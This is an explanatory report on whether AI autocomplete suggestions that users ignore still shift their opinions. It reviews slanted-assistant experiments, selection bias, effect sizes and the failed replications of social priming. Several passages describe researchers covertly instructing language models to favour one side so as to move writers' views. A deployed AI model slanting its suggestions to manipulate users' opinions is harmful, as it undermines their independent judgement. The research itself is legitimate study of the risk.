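# Influence from AI Suggestions That People See but Do Not Accept: Which Effects Are Likely to Replicate

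## What counts as influence from a suggestion nobody accepted?

AI writing assistants and decision aids show people suggested sentences, numbers and verdicts. An *unaccepted suggestion* is AI output on a user's screen that the user neither inserts nor copies, and whose answer the user does not adopt. *Exposure-only influence* is a change in what a person writes, judges or believes that comes from seeing an unaccepted suggestion. Since 2023, a handful of experiments seem to have found this influence, because opinions moved towards the AI's side even among people who used none of its text. Whether the effect would hold up in careful replications is an open question.

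In one of those experiments, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write a short essay on standardized testing in education. Some participants had an autocomplete tool that the researchers had instructed to favour testing, and it suggested phrases of about 24 words that they could accept by pressing tab (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Suppose one of these writers pauses after a first sentence, and grey text appears with the claim that tests hold every applicant to the same standard. The writer does not press tab and types a sentence about exam stress instead, and the grey text disappears. What could the suggestion still have changed?

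### Four outcomes

It could have changed the words. "Yardstick" might turn up two paragraphs later. Researchers usually look for this by comparing phrases across groups, as Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021), in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition*, did with emails. In one of their scenarios, phrases from "hope you are doing well" were 4 to 12 times as common when people had suggestions. (That count includes text people accepted, so it illustrates the outcome and is no evidence of exposure-only influence.)

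The suggestion could have changed which topics the writer covers. The writer had been thinking about stress and now also writes about fairness between applicants, perhaps to argue that tests don't ensure it. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, measured this by sorting essays about social media into twenty topics and checking which ones the AI had raised.

Judgements are a different sort of outcome because they come as a number or a yes or no. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether an array of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They switched in about 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed. In the rest, the AI's answer was an unaccepted suggestion, and the open question is whether it affected their later answers. *Warning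 people about the risk of AI error* measured a later effect of this kind. People classified tissue samples with a biased AI's recommendations and then without them, and the researchers counted how often people repeated the AI's errors, but did not limit the count to advice that people had rejected.

The last outcome is the attitude a person reports afterwards. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked participants after the writing task whether social media was good for society overall, with other questions in between to make the purpose less obvious. The boldest claims about unaccepted suggestions concern this outcome, which can easily diverge from the others. For example, a writer who brings up fairness only to rebut it has taken a topic from the AI but kept the old opinion, so even good evidence that suggestions influence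 topics doesn't show that they change attitudes.

### Unread, passed over, rejected

When a log contains no tab press, the writer may never have read the suggestion, may have read it and kept typing, or may have considered and rejected it.

People probably often leave suggestions unread. In the email study, people accepted and kept a suggestion from only 14.8% of the lists that appeared. Buschek and colleagues warn that people may not have noticed the lists they dismissed, because continuing to type dismissed a list. One writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed typed fast on purpose to stop the assistant from showing him suggestions. Unread suggestions cannot persuade anyone, so including them reduces the average effect.

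There is slight evidence that people notice suggestions they pass over. In *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (2024), nine people typed 42 sentences with and without suggestions, which let the researchers compare the same keystroke in the same context. A correct suggestion slowed the typist by about 9 milliseconds and an incorrect one by about 50. The typists therefore noticed something, but nine people is a very small sample, and a delay of a twentieth of a second is weak evidence that anyone took in a meaning, let alone an argument.

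Deliberate rejection is easiest to see where the interface forces a decision. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions on a draft proposal, four of them deliberately flawed, and had them accept or reject each one. Students who also had to write down their reasons rejected 59% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 35% for students who only had to choose. Someone who writes a reason for rejecting a suggestion has presumably read it, although Tao and colleagues found that students often engaged only superficially with writing their reasons.

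Very few tools record these encounters separately. A prototype in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) comes close. Sixteen employees of a software company used it for a week. Its AI "partners" first appeared as a small tag, and the suggestion stayed hidden until the writer clicked. The writers left 641 of the 1,100 tags unopened, opened 215 and went no further, and asked the AI to write or revise text in the other 244 cases. They rejected the resulting text 38 times.

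Inline text appears at the cursor whether or not the writer wants it, so there is no such click, and researchers can only estimate how long people spend evaluating it. Bhat and colleagues reanalyzed the logs of the 2023 social media experiment and found that suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds of an average session of roughly 250 seconds. By comparing this with the pauses of people who had no assistant, they estimated that people spent at least 37 seconds evaluating suggestions. This average includes everyone who had the assistant, and people who accepted nothing may well have spent less.

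People can also accept suggestions without fully reading them, so acceptance is a poor measure of reading in this direction too. In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) quizzed 62 people on drafts they had just produced with an AI, reasoning that information can enter a draft without its author properly taking it in. Two writers in *Reactive Writers* said they came to trust the assistant enough to press tab before reading to the end of the sentence. People who accept many suggestions therefore may not have read more of the AI's argument than people who accept none.

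Most unaccepted suggestions are shown to people who accept others. If a writer takes one suggestion, ignores ten and then changes her mind, we can't tell which of the eleven changed it. Researchers have therefore focused on people who accept no suggestions. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, these were about one in four of the participants who had the assistant.

### Retyping an idea in one's own words

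Some writers reject a suggestion's wording but use its idea, and it is unclear whether that counts as accepting the suggestion. One participant in *Reactive Writers* rejected a suggestion and then wanted to "put my spin on" it. Another, who reworded what the AI offered, described the result as "the same ideas, but just written differently". A software engineer in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* recalled a suggestion about debugging that became "a kind of my idea".

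The most workable rule is to judge acceptance by wording. A person accepts a suggestion if they retype it word for word or nearly so, but not if they put its idea in their own words. In the second case, whatever the suggestion changed counts as exposure-only influence. Numbers and verdicts can't be reworded in this way, so giving the AI's answer counts as accepting it, but moving part of the way towards it does not.

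If taking up a suggestion's idea counted as acceptance, an unaccepted suggestion could not, by definition, influence which topics people write about. If only pressing tab counted, people who copied a suggestion by hand would be classed as having refused it. The rule in between counts copying by hand as acceptance, but not taking up the idea. Its drawback is that a person who "accepted nothing" may have spent ten minutes developing the AI's point.

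Resemblance to a suggestion does not by itself show influence. Influence is the difference between people who saw the suggestion and comparable people who did not. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people write about an O. Henry story with and without an AI suggestion, and scored how close each response came in meaning to that suggestion (1 would be identical). The average was 0.676 with the suggestion in view and 0.642 without it. Nearly all of the resemblance came from having read the same story, and the difference of 0.034 was small enough to be chance. Even a larger difference would not have shown the effect of seeing a suggestion without accepting it, because 37 of the 47 people reported using the suggestion.

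### Two routes to a changed opinion

Seeing a suggestion could alter an attitude in two ways:

- Direct: seeing the suggestion → opinion
- Through writing: seeing the suggestion → a different essay → opinion

On the direct route, reading the suggestion is enough to influence the writer. The writer in the testing case learns something, meets an argument she had not thought of, or defers a little to a source that sounds expert. Jakesch and colleagues discuss the first two as informational influence and the last as normative influence, and doubt that either fully explains their results.

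The idea that suggestions can influence people through what they write rests on older psychology. People who feel they freely chose to write an essay against their own view commonly report an attitude closer to the essay afterwards. Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm (2018), in *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation*, used this procedure in two studies, with 44 and 106 participants. One explanation is cognitive dissonance: the mismatch between essay and opinion is uncomfortable, and the opinion is easier to change than the essay. Another is self-perception, in which people infer what they think partly from what they have just written. Bhat and colleagues add self-persuasion, the finding that arguments people produce or elaborate themselves persuade them more than arguments from outside.

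If the grey text about yardsticks leads the writer to compose her own paragraph on fairness, she may change her own mind without accepting any suggestion. Suggestions can presumably also push writers the other way. Two people in *Reactive Writers* disliked what the assistant offered and wanted to argue against it, and writing a rebuttal seems at least as likely to harden a view as to soften it. An average change of zero among people who accepted nothing could therefore hide real changes in opposite directions.

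Williams-Ceci used the phrase "mere exposure to the suggestions" when talking to Dolan, but it fits only the direct route. If the effect depends on writing the essay, it should be weak or absent in people who glance at an AI's text and have nothing to write.

Psychologists have named several effects that might operate through one route or the other. In anchoring, a number or answer that a person has considered pulls their own later estimate toward it. Repetition makes statements seem truer (the illusory truth effect) and things more likeable (the mere-exposure effect). In cueing of ideas, reading about a topic makes it come to mind more readily when a person decides what to write next. Social priming is the claim that incidental cues, such as words about old age, change unrelated social behaviour without the person's awareness. It largely failed to replicate in other laboratories.

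### Effect sizes, replication and preregistration

Studies in this area use different scales, so comparing them takes a common unit. The usual one is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread between people. Dividing the difference between two groups by the SD gives the effect size *d*. Say that people who write without suggestions rate standardized testing 3.0 on a five-point scale, people who see suggestions rate it 3.12, and the SD is 1.2. Then

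*d* = (3.12 − 3.0) / 1.2 = 0.1.

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 SD means that about 54% of the people shown suggestions give answers above the other group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. If only half of the people shown suggestions read them, and the other half were unaffected, the readers' answers moved by 0.2 SD on average.

Jakesch and colleagues scored the opinion in each post from −1 to 1. The groups with an assistant differed from the group without one by about 0.29, and the SD was 0.58, so *d* = 0.5. They call that effect large, but it is medium by the convention most psychologists follow. Answers to the later survey differed by only 0.22 and 0.19 SD in the two assistant groups. All these figures cover everyone who had the assistant, including people who accepted many of its suggestions.

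For comparison, the median published effect in psychology is a correlation of 0.13 to 0.19, according to a review by Gandhi and colleagues cited in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups*. For two groups of equal size, that is a *d* of roughly 0.26 to 0.39. Journals prefer positive results, which inflates such figures. After correcting for this, the review estimates a correlation of perhaps 0.10 at most, or a *d* of about 0.2.

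A *direct replication* repeats a study with the same procedure and new participants. The second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 1,097 participants, was not a direct replication because it used a newer model (GPT-4), measured opinions weeks beforehand, and covered four new topics, including fracking and the death penalty. Opinions again moved towards the AI's side, which is good evidence that the overall effect is not specific to the topic of testing. But only a direct replication tests the original finding itself. If opinions had not moved in the second experiment, nobody could have known whether the first result was a fluke or opinions on the new topics were harder to change.

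*Preregistration* means filing a public, dated plan of the hypotheses, sample and analysis before anyone has seen the outcomes. Welzel and Vincent acknowledge that they did not do this, and their results show why it matters. They compared writing with and without AI on four measures of similarity and got p-values of 0.050, 0.029, 0.086 and 0.004. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if only chance were at work.) With four independent tests and no real effect, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is about 19%. A standard correction divides that threshold by four, to 0.0125, and only the last result, on matching sentiment, falls below it. They suggest that future studies could name one main measure in advance.

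Analysts have even more choices when they study people who accepted nothing, because they also decide who belongs in that group. Someone may accept a phrase and delete it a minute later; Buschek and colleagues counted a suggestion as accepted only if it stayed in the final email. Someone else may retype half a suggested sentence by hand, or type so fast that hardly any suggestions appear. An analyst could reasonably include or exclude each of these people, and one who already knows their survey answers can, without meaning to cheat, settle on the grouping that shows an effect.

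## Did people who accepted no suggestions change their opinions?

The claim that ignored suggestions can change opinions comes mainly from two studies, one by Jakesch and colleagues and a later pair of experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Four researchers worked on both, so the later study is not an independent check on the earlier one. Together they are good evidence that a slanted writing assistant shifts the average opinion of the people who have it, but much weaker evidence about *non-accepters*, the people who had the assistant and took none of its text. Jakesch and colleagues give no opinion result for non-accepters, and press accounts of the 2026 study report one without giving a number. Even a number could be misleading, because non-accepters may have held different opinions from other participants before they saw any suggestions.

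### Two studies of slanted assistants

In the 2023 study, 1,506 people in the United States wrote at least five sentences on a mock Reddit page about whether social media is good for society. Jakesch and colleagues randomly gave 508 of them an assistant set up to favour social media and 491 an assistant set up to criticize it. The other 507 wrote alone. OpenAI's GPT-3 generated the suggestions. About 1.5 seconds after a writer paused, a suggestion began to appear letter by letter, and the writer could accept it one word at a time. Accepting even one word presumably excluded a person from the group that accepted no suggestions.

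The researchers wanted a strong slant, to find out what such a tool could do. They put a hidden instruction before each participant's text, but GPT-3's suggestions still tended to agree with participants who argued firmly for the other side, so they added another hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Independent judges rated 86% of the complete suggested sentences as supporting the intended view, compared with 62% of suggestions that finished a sentence the participant had begun. People who wrote everything themselves may therefore have seen a milder slant than people who let the assistant start their sentences.

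People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue the assistant's side in their posts as people who wrote alone, an effect of about 0.5 SD. The effects in the later survey were smaller, at 0.22 and 0.19 SD. In that survey, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of people who wrote alone.

On average, people with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences on their own, wrote about 25% together with the assistant, and accepted 11.5% from it unchanged. One in ten let the assistant write more than three quarters of their post. One in four, or roughly 250 people, accepted no suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues don't report this group's average opinion in the posts or its survey answers.

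The closest evidence from Jakesch and colleagues is a comparison by writing time. Among people who took less than 160 seconds, posts in the assistant groups differed from the control group's by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1. Among people who took four to six minutes, the difference was 0.20 (*d* = 0.34). The researchers conclude that people hastily accepting suggestions cannot explain the whole effect, which seems right. But slow writers accept suggestions too, and the comparison covers what people wrote, not what they said they believed afterwards.

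Anyone could calculate the missing survey figure from the team's online data, but it would be imprecise. With about 125 non-accepters per assistant and 507 controls, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 0.10 SD. If the true effect on non-accepters were 0.2 SD, as large as the average for everyone, a test would detect it only about half the time.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied more people (2,582 in two preregistered experiments) and found a larger average effect. After writing about standardized testing, people with the biased autocomplete held opinions nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group did, on a five-point scale. The press accounts don't give the SD. If it was about 1.2, half a point is roughly 0.4 SD, or twice the 2023 survey effect. According to Dolan, roughly 30% accepted no suggested words in this experiment.

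### "Even including" and "even among"

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". Read literally, this describes an average over everyone assigned to see suggestions, so it doesn't show whether the people who accepted none changed their opinions. Comparing that average with the average for everyone assigned to see no suggestions gives what statisticians call the *intention-to-treat effect*. Including the non-accepters is good practice, since dropping them would spoil the random assignment. It also makes a positive result more impressive, because people who ignored the tool would normally dilute its effect.

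Suppose that the average effect was 0.45 points and that exactly 30% of people accepted nothing. Then

0.7 × (effect on accepters) + 0.3 × (effect on non-accepters) = 0.45.

Accepters moved 0.45 points towards the AI's side if non-accepters did the same, 0.64 if non-accepters did not move, and 0.73 if non-accepters moved 0.2 points away from it. All three cases are consistent with the statement that attitudes shifted "even including" people who accepted no suggestions.

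Dolan made a stronger claim, about a subgroup, when he wrote that the shift occurred "even among the roughly thirty percent" who accepted no words. The body of Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* uses the cautious "including", but according to the line under its headline, suggestions can nudge people "even when users ignore them". The same reporter retold the story for students in Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, writing that the half-point shift was "true even for people who saw but didn't use any" of the suggestions. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* also uses "including".

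Researchers who cite the study have claimed less. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, a study of gender bias in AI-assisted student essays, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) cite it for a shift towards the AI's position that most participants did not notice. They make no claim about people who accepted no suggestions. What Bhat and colleagues cite is more informative, because three of the four worked on both opinion studies. They argue that suggestions influence writing whether or not people accept them, so a subgroup result on attitudes would have been an obvious one to cite, but they cite both studies only for the overall shift. This is weak evidence that no strong subgroup result existed when they wrote.

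Dolan may still be right. If the 1,485 people in the testing experiment were split evenly between its three groups, about 150 people had the autocomplete and accepted nothing. Comparing them with 495 controls would give a margin of error of about ±0.18 SD, small enough to detect a shift of half a point. The team could well have made that comparison. But none of the four press accounts gives the non-accepters' average, a margin of error, or the group they were compared with. It is also unclear from these accounts whether the preregistered plan included this analysis and how the team classified people who retyped a suggestion by hand.

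People who accepted no suggestions could easily have changed their opinions by a different amount than everyone else if they were disproportionately people who disagreed with the assistant and noticed its slant. In the 2023 study, people whose views the assistant contradicted accepted less of its text, and 30% of them noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10% of people whose views it supported.

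### Why non-accepters differ from the control group

Random assignment makes the people with an assistant comparable to the people without one, but only as whole groups. It doesn't make the people who accepted no suggestions comparable to the whole control group, because their own choices determined who was in that subgroup. The right comparison is with the people in the control group who would also have accepted none, but they can't be identified because they were never shown any suggestions.

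The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed mostly accepted suggestions because they broadly agreed with them. One described reading each suggestion and accepting it if it matched their view. Another wanted to get rid of the suggested text because it differed from their opinion. If most people behave like this, opponents of the AI's position will be overrepresented among people who accepted no suggestions, regardless of whether the suggestions changed anyone's opinion.

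A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that half of all participants lean to the AI's side and average 4 on a five-point scale, while the other half lean against it and average 2. Suppose also that the suggestions have no effect on anyone. The control group then averages 3.00, and so do the 1,000 people who have the assistant. Now let 20% of the people who lean to the AI's side accept nothing, and 40% of the people who lean against it. That makes 100 supporters and 200 opponents, whose average is

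(100 × 4 + 200 × 2) / 300 = 2.67.

Nobody changed their opinion, but the non-accepters' average is a third of a point further from the AI's side than the control group's 3.00, so the suggestions seem to have pushed them away. If the two rates are swapped, non-accepters average 3.33, and the suggestions seem to have persuaded people who never used them.

| Group (suggestions have no effect) | Lean to the AI's side | Lean against it | Average opinion | Apparent shift |
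|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 500 | 500 | 3.00 | – |
| Accepted nothing (20% and 40%) | 100 | 200 | 2.67 | −0.33 |
| Accepted something | 400 | 300 | 3.14 | +0.14 |
| Accepted nothing (40% and 20%) | 200 | 100 | 3.33 | +0.33 |
| Accepted something | 300 | 400 | 2.86 | −0.14 |

The false shift equals the gap in opinion between the two camps multiplied by the difference between supporters' share of the non-accepters and their share of all participants. Here the gap is 2, and supporters are a third of the non-accepters but half of all participants, so the false shift is 2 × (1/3 − 1/2) = −0.33. With an SD of 1.2, that is about 0.28 SD, more than either survey effect in the 2023 study. The rates in the example aren't extreme, since 30% of people accept nothing overall, the same share that Dolan reports.

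The results for people who accept suggestions are misleading too. With the original rates, they average 3.14 and seem to have moved slightly towards the AI, although the suggestions again had no effect. This weakens one of Jakesch and colleagues' arguments about mechanism. They found the strongest influence among people who often accepted suggestions, and took this as evidence that writing the AI's opinions changed people's own. That may be true, but people who already agreed with the AI would also have accepted more suggestions, and their posts would have leaned further towards its side anyway.

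### Which way does the error run?

If people reject suggestions because they disagree with them, non-accepters would start out further from the AI's position, on average, than the control group. Comparing the two groups' final opinions would then understate how much the suggestions moved the non-accepters. If non-accepters still ended up closer to the AI's position than the control group did, the true effect on them would be larger than the measured difference. This is the best argument for taking seriously the claim that suggestions change opinions even among people who accept none.

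That difference may be too large to be plausible. If the non-accepters in the testing experiment started 0.33 points below the control group, as in the example, and finished 0.45 points above it, the suggestions must have moved them by 0.78 points. The average effect over everyone was also about 0.45 points, so people who accepted text would have moved by only 0.31. It is hard to believe that the suggestions had more than twice as much effect on people who accepted none of them as on people who accepted some. So either the non-accepters finished less than half a point above the control group, or they leaned against the AI much less than in the example.

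There is reason to doubt that people who accepted no suggestions leaned much against the assistant's view beforehand. The 2023 study probably exaggerates the link between already agreeing with the assistant and accepting its suggestions, because Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions at the start. They worried that participants would feel committed to their first answer, so they asked at the end what participants had believed before the study. The assistants had shifted even these recollections, by 14% of a standard deviation. Someone who accepted a lot of text and was persuaded by it might honestly report having agreed all along.

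People also reject suggestions for reasons mostly unrelated to the topic. Of the 19 writers in *Reactive Writers*, three found the assistant a constant intrusion, and only one of them objected mainly to its opinion. Of the other two, one was a trained writer who disliked its style and sense of structure, and one found it unoriginal. Another participant rejected a suggestion because it described something outside their experience. If confident writers accept fewer suggestions and also happen to favour standardized testing, non-accepters would lean towards the AI's side from the start, and their existing opinions would look like the result of persuasion.

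Using two assistants with opposite slants, as the 2023 study did, removes some of this error. If confident writers reject both assistants and tend to like social media, they raise the average of the non-accepters equally in both groups, so the difference between the groups doesn't change. But the error remains when people reject suggestions because they disagree with them. The people who accepted nothing from the favourable assistant would be mostly critics of social media, while those who accepted nothing from the critical assistant would be mostly fans. With the rates in the example, these groups would average 2.67 and 3.33 respectively, even if neither assistant had changed anyone's mind. This false difference is twice as large as in a comparison with the control group.

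### What a baseline repairs

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues collected participants' opinions weeks before the writing task, which makes the average result more convincing. According to Dolan, people with the assistant moved from their earlier positions towards the AI's side, while the control group did not. In the testing experiment, the "shift" was only a difference between the groups' opinions after writing.

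In the worked example as it stands, measuring opinions before the task also removes the false effect caused by the groups' different starting opinions. The non-accepters averaged 2.67 both before and after the task, so their change is zero, as is the control group's.

A baseline measurement can't correct for differences in how people's opinions would have changed without the suggestions. Opinions can change over several weeks, and people accept or reject a suggestion according to what they think that day. Suppose everyone scores 3 at baseline. By the day of the task, half have risen to 3.5, towards the AI's position, and half have fallen to 2.5. The control group still averages 3, so it shows no change. If 20% of those who rose and 40% of those who fell accept no suggestions, the non-accepters average 2.83. They seem to have moved 0.17 points away from the AI's position since baseline, although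 the suggestions had no effect. If the two rates were swapped, they would seem to have moved 0.17 points towards it.

Writing the essay can cause the same problem. People who compose every sentence themselves may become more sure of their opinion than less engaged writers do. If the people who accepted no suggestions were the more engaged writers, their opinions would have changed differently from the control group's average even without the assistant. The control group's average change of zero doesn't rule this out, because some of its members may have become more favourable and others less.

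Many analysts would adjust for the baseline in a regression rather than subtract it, which works less well when the baseline answers are noisy. If about 70% of the variation in those answers reflects stable opinion and the rest is noise, the adjustment removes only about 70% of the starting gap. In the worked example, this would leave a false shift of about 0.10 points.

The recollections that Jakesch and colleagues collected can't serve as a baseline because the assistants had already shifted them. Adjusting for them would remove part of the effect that the researchers wanted to measure.

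A careful baseline analysis of non-accepters would be considerably better than comparing their final answers with the control group's, but the press accounts don't mention one. It would also require assuming that, without suggestions, non-accepters would have changed as much as the control group did. This design can't confirm that assumption, even with more data.

### The same arguments as a static list

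The testing experiment had a third group that comes closer to answering the question. These people read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without autocomplete, so they had no suggestions to accept. Because the researchers, not the participants, decided who read the list, comparing this group with the control group avoids the selection problem.

Dolan reports that the autocomplete had a stronger effect than the list. This is some evidence against the idea that seeing the AI's arguments is enough, because both groups saw them. The press accounts don't include how far the list moved opinions compared with writing alone. If, for example, the list moved them by 0.35 points and autocomplete by 0.45, reading would account for most of the effect. The case for influence through exposure alone would look much weaker if the list did almost nothing.

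The extra effect of autocomplete has at least two possible explanations. About 70% of the people who had it accepted some text, and putting the AI's words into their essays may have changed their minds. A suggestion may also be more persuasive when it appears at the cursor, fitted to the sentence the writer is composing, than when the writer read it in a list several minutes earlier. Only the second explanation would apply to someone who accepted nothing. People with autocomplete may also have read more suggestions, since it offers something new at every pause, whereas a person can skim a list once.

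Williams-Ceci seems to favour the explanation that people's opinions shift because of what they write. She told Dolan that the shift had something to do with suggestions leading people to write in more biased ways. Besides cognitive dissonance and self-perception, she mentioned *biased scanning*, in which writing about one side of an issue keeps that side's arguments more available in memory. Under all three explanations, people who accepted no suggestions would change their opinions only if the suggestions had also changed the sentences they wrote themselves. This doesn't fit well with her other remark that mere exposure may be enough.

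### Warnings that did not help

The second experiment also tested whether warnings protect people. Some participants were told before writing that the tool was biased, and others were told right afterwards. The researchers expected the early warning to help, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. Williams-Ceci said neither warning "made any dent" in the shift.

The press accounts differ on what the warning was. Science News compares it to the general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Scientific American quotes Mor Naaman, a co-author, as saying the team had told people to be careful because the AI would be, or had been, biased. This matters because people probably ignore general disclaimers, which they see all the time, whereas they can use a specific warning to work out which way to correct for the bias.

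The finding that nothing helped is also less precise than it sounds. If the 1,097 participants were divided equally between no assistant, an assistant, an assistant with a warning and an assistant with a debriefing, each group had about 274 people. The margin of error on the difference between two such groups is about ±0.17 SD, or somewhat less after adjusting for the baseline. If a warning halved an effect of 0.3 SD, the study could quite easily have missed it. But warnings seem unlikely to have removed most of the effect.

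To judge whether suggestions influence people who don't accept them, we would need to know how the early warning affected acceptance, but none of the press accounts gives acceptance rates for the people who were warned. Learning that the tool was biased might well have led them to accept less of its text. If they accepted much less and their opinions still shifted as far, that would be decent evidence that accepting the text was not what changed their minds, and the evidence would come from randomly assigned groups. If they accepted as much as everyone else, we would learn little from the failed warning about suggestions that people ignore.

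## Why did social priming fail, and what marks an effect that survives?

If merely seeing a suggestion can change an opinion, the effect resembles social priming, which psychologists once thought they had established in hundreds of experiments. Unlike a *prime*, the word or picture that is supposed to influence people, an AI suggestion usually makes a claim about the question the writer is considering. But the research habits that filled the priming literature with false results exist in other fields too, and the effects that survived replication share some features.

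### Words about old age

In the most famous of these experiments, Bargh, Chen and Burrows gave 30 New York University students sets of five scrambled words and asked them to make a four-word sentence from each (*Automaticity of Social Behavior*, 1996). For half the students, the sets included words associated with old age, such as "bingo", "wrinkle" and "Florida", but none about slowness. As the students left for the lift, an assistant with a hidden stopwatch timed them over the first 9.75 metres. Those who had seen the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others 7.30. A repeat with 30 new students gave 8.20 and 7.23 seconds. In a separate check, only one of 19 students noticed any connection between the words and old people, so Bargh and colleagues concluded that the effect was unconscious.

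*Behavioral Priming* (Doyen, Klein and colleagues, 2012) repeated the experiment in Brussels with 120 students, using infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. Students who had seen the words walked slightly faster than the others, not slower (6.27 against 6.39 seconds), and the difference was well within chance. In a second experiment, with 50 students and ten experimenters, the researchers led half of the experimenters to expect that the words would slow people down and the other half to expect the opposite. The sensors recorded slower walking after the words (6.95 against 6.52 seconds) only when the experimenter expected it. Experimenters who expected faster walking recorded it on their own stopwatches, although the sensors showed no difference.

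The second experiment shows how an experimenter's expectations could produce the famous result, but it was as small as the original, with only about a dozen students in each of its four groups. Bargh and colleagues also say that their experimenter in New York picked prepared packets at random to avoid knowing which words a student would see, so expectations may not explain the original result, which could equally have been luck.

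The effect had failed before. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a blog's reanalysis of the studies available by 2012, puts the original effects at *d* = 1.04 and 0.79. In 1998 a Dutch team led by Ap Dijksterhuis made the same comparison twice and got 0.25 and 0.29, neither significant. But the team was mainly interested in another condition, in which people also thought about a particular old woman and then walked faster. They attributed the weak basic effect to interference from an extra task in their procedure. Other teams likewise reported that the words worked only for some people or in some conditions, and readers counted their papers as support.

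Replication Index pooled 15 priming tests, corrected for unpublished failures, and estimated an average effect of 0.42, with a margin of error from just below zero to 0.71. The true effect in any new study could plausibly have been anything from −0.10 to 1.03. Daniel Kahneman, who had featured priming in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, urged its leading researchers to settle the matter together. They never ran the study, although 400 participants would have given them about a 98% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4.

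### Flags, banknotes and professors

A single replication can fail by chance, so psychologists began running the same experiment in many places at once. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reported the first Many Labs project, in which 6,344 people in 36 samples took part in a single session of short experiments in a web browser. Ten of the 13 effects tested replicated, including anchoring, and one had weak support. The other two, both social priming effects, did not replicate.

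In one of these, participants estimated what time of day four photographs were taken. For some participants, two of the photographs contained an American flag. They then answered eight questions on political issues such as abortion and gun control. In Carter and colleagues' original study, the flag made Americans' answers more conservative, and the same researchers had reported that a single exposure still had an effect up to eight months later. In the other experiment, a faint picture of hundred-dollar bills lay behind a page of demographic questions, and participants then rated how fair they found the existing social system. Neither the flag nor the money changed people's answers in the replications. Both original teams supplied their materials, and Klein and colleagues added three questions that the flag researchers thought might identify the people who respond.

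The flag experiment is the closest of these cases to influence from AI suggestions, since it tested whether a cue on a screen changes political opinions reported moments later. Participants' carelessness can't explain why it failed, because the same sessions produced other effects. People agreed more with a quotation praising rebellion when they thought that George Washington had said it than when they thought Osama bin Laden had. They also reported watching more television when the answer options ran to higher numbers. In both cases the cue gave them information relevant to the question, or seemed to, whereas a flag in a photograph gives no information about gun control.

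Professor priming also failed to replicate, even though participants spend minutes on the prime rather than seeing a faint picture. In a 1998 study by Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg, people who had imagined life as a professor did 13% better on a trivia test than people who had imagined life as a football hooligan. O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested the effect in 40 laboratories, using a new protocol that Dijksterhuis helped to develop. Participants wrote about themselves in one role or the other for five minutes and then answered 30 questions. In the 23 laboratories that met all the inclusion conditions, with 4,493 participants, the difference was 0.14%.

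Before that project, the original researchers had rerun the study twice and found an effect of 2–3%, which appeared only in men. O'Donnell and colleagues therefore recruited men and women in roughly equal numbers, and found no difference in the effect between them either. Patterns that researchers notice only after looking at the results often fail to replicate.

### Does it matter who repeats the study?

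In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) collected every close replication they could find, 70 in all, covering 49 original findings. They counted a replication as successful if it produced a significant effect in the original direction.

| Replication team | Replications | Successful | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included an original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
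| Independent | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

The margin of error for the independent teams is only about ±0.03, so their failures show that the effects they looked for were, on average, too small to matter.

Low power can't explain why none of the 52 replications succeeded. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect that exists. The median replication had 126 participants. If every true effect had been 0.2 SD, a study of that size would have detected it about one time in five, and roughly ten of the 52 should have succeeded. If every true effect had been zero, chance would have produced one or two successes in the right direction on average, and none about a quarter of the time.

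Defenders of priming have suggested that the original researchers have a special skill, or that the effects depend on conditions nobody has written down. More than 160 researchers worked on the independent replications, so the skill would have to be very rare. A simpler explanation is that people who repeat their own study have more reason to keep trying until it works and to leave failures unpublished. Preregistration makes this harder, and only one of the 27 preregistered replications succeeded, compared with 11 of the 43 others. Successful replications were also smaller, with a median of 60 participants against 132 for the failures. If the effects were real, the larger studies should have found them more often.

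### The case for priming

The serious defence of priming rests on *meta-analyses*, which pool the results of many earlier studies. Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *From Primed Concepts to Action*, pooled 352 effects of word primes on behaviour and found an average *d* of about 0.35. They thought that selective publication had inflated it only slightly. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, covered 351 studies with many kinds of primes and found an average of 0.37. Unpublished results still averaged 0.26. One method of correcting for selective publication left an effect of 0.14, even on the assumption that journals were 10,000 times as likely to publish a positive result as any other.

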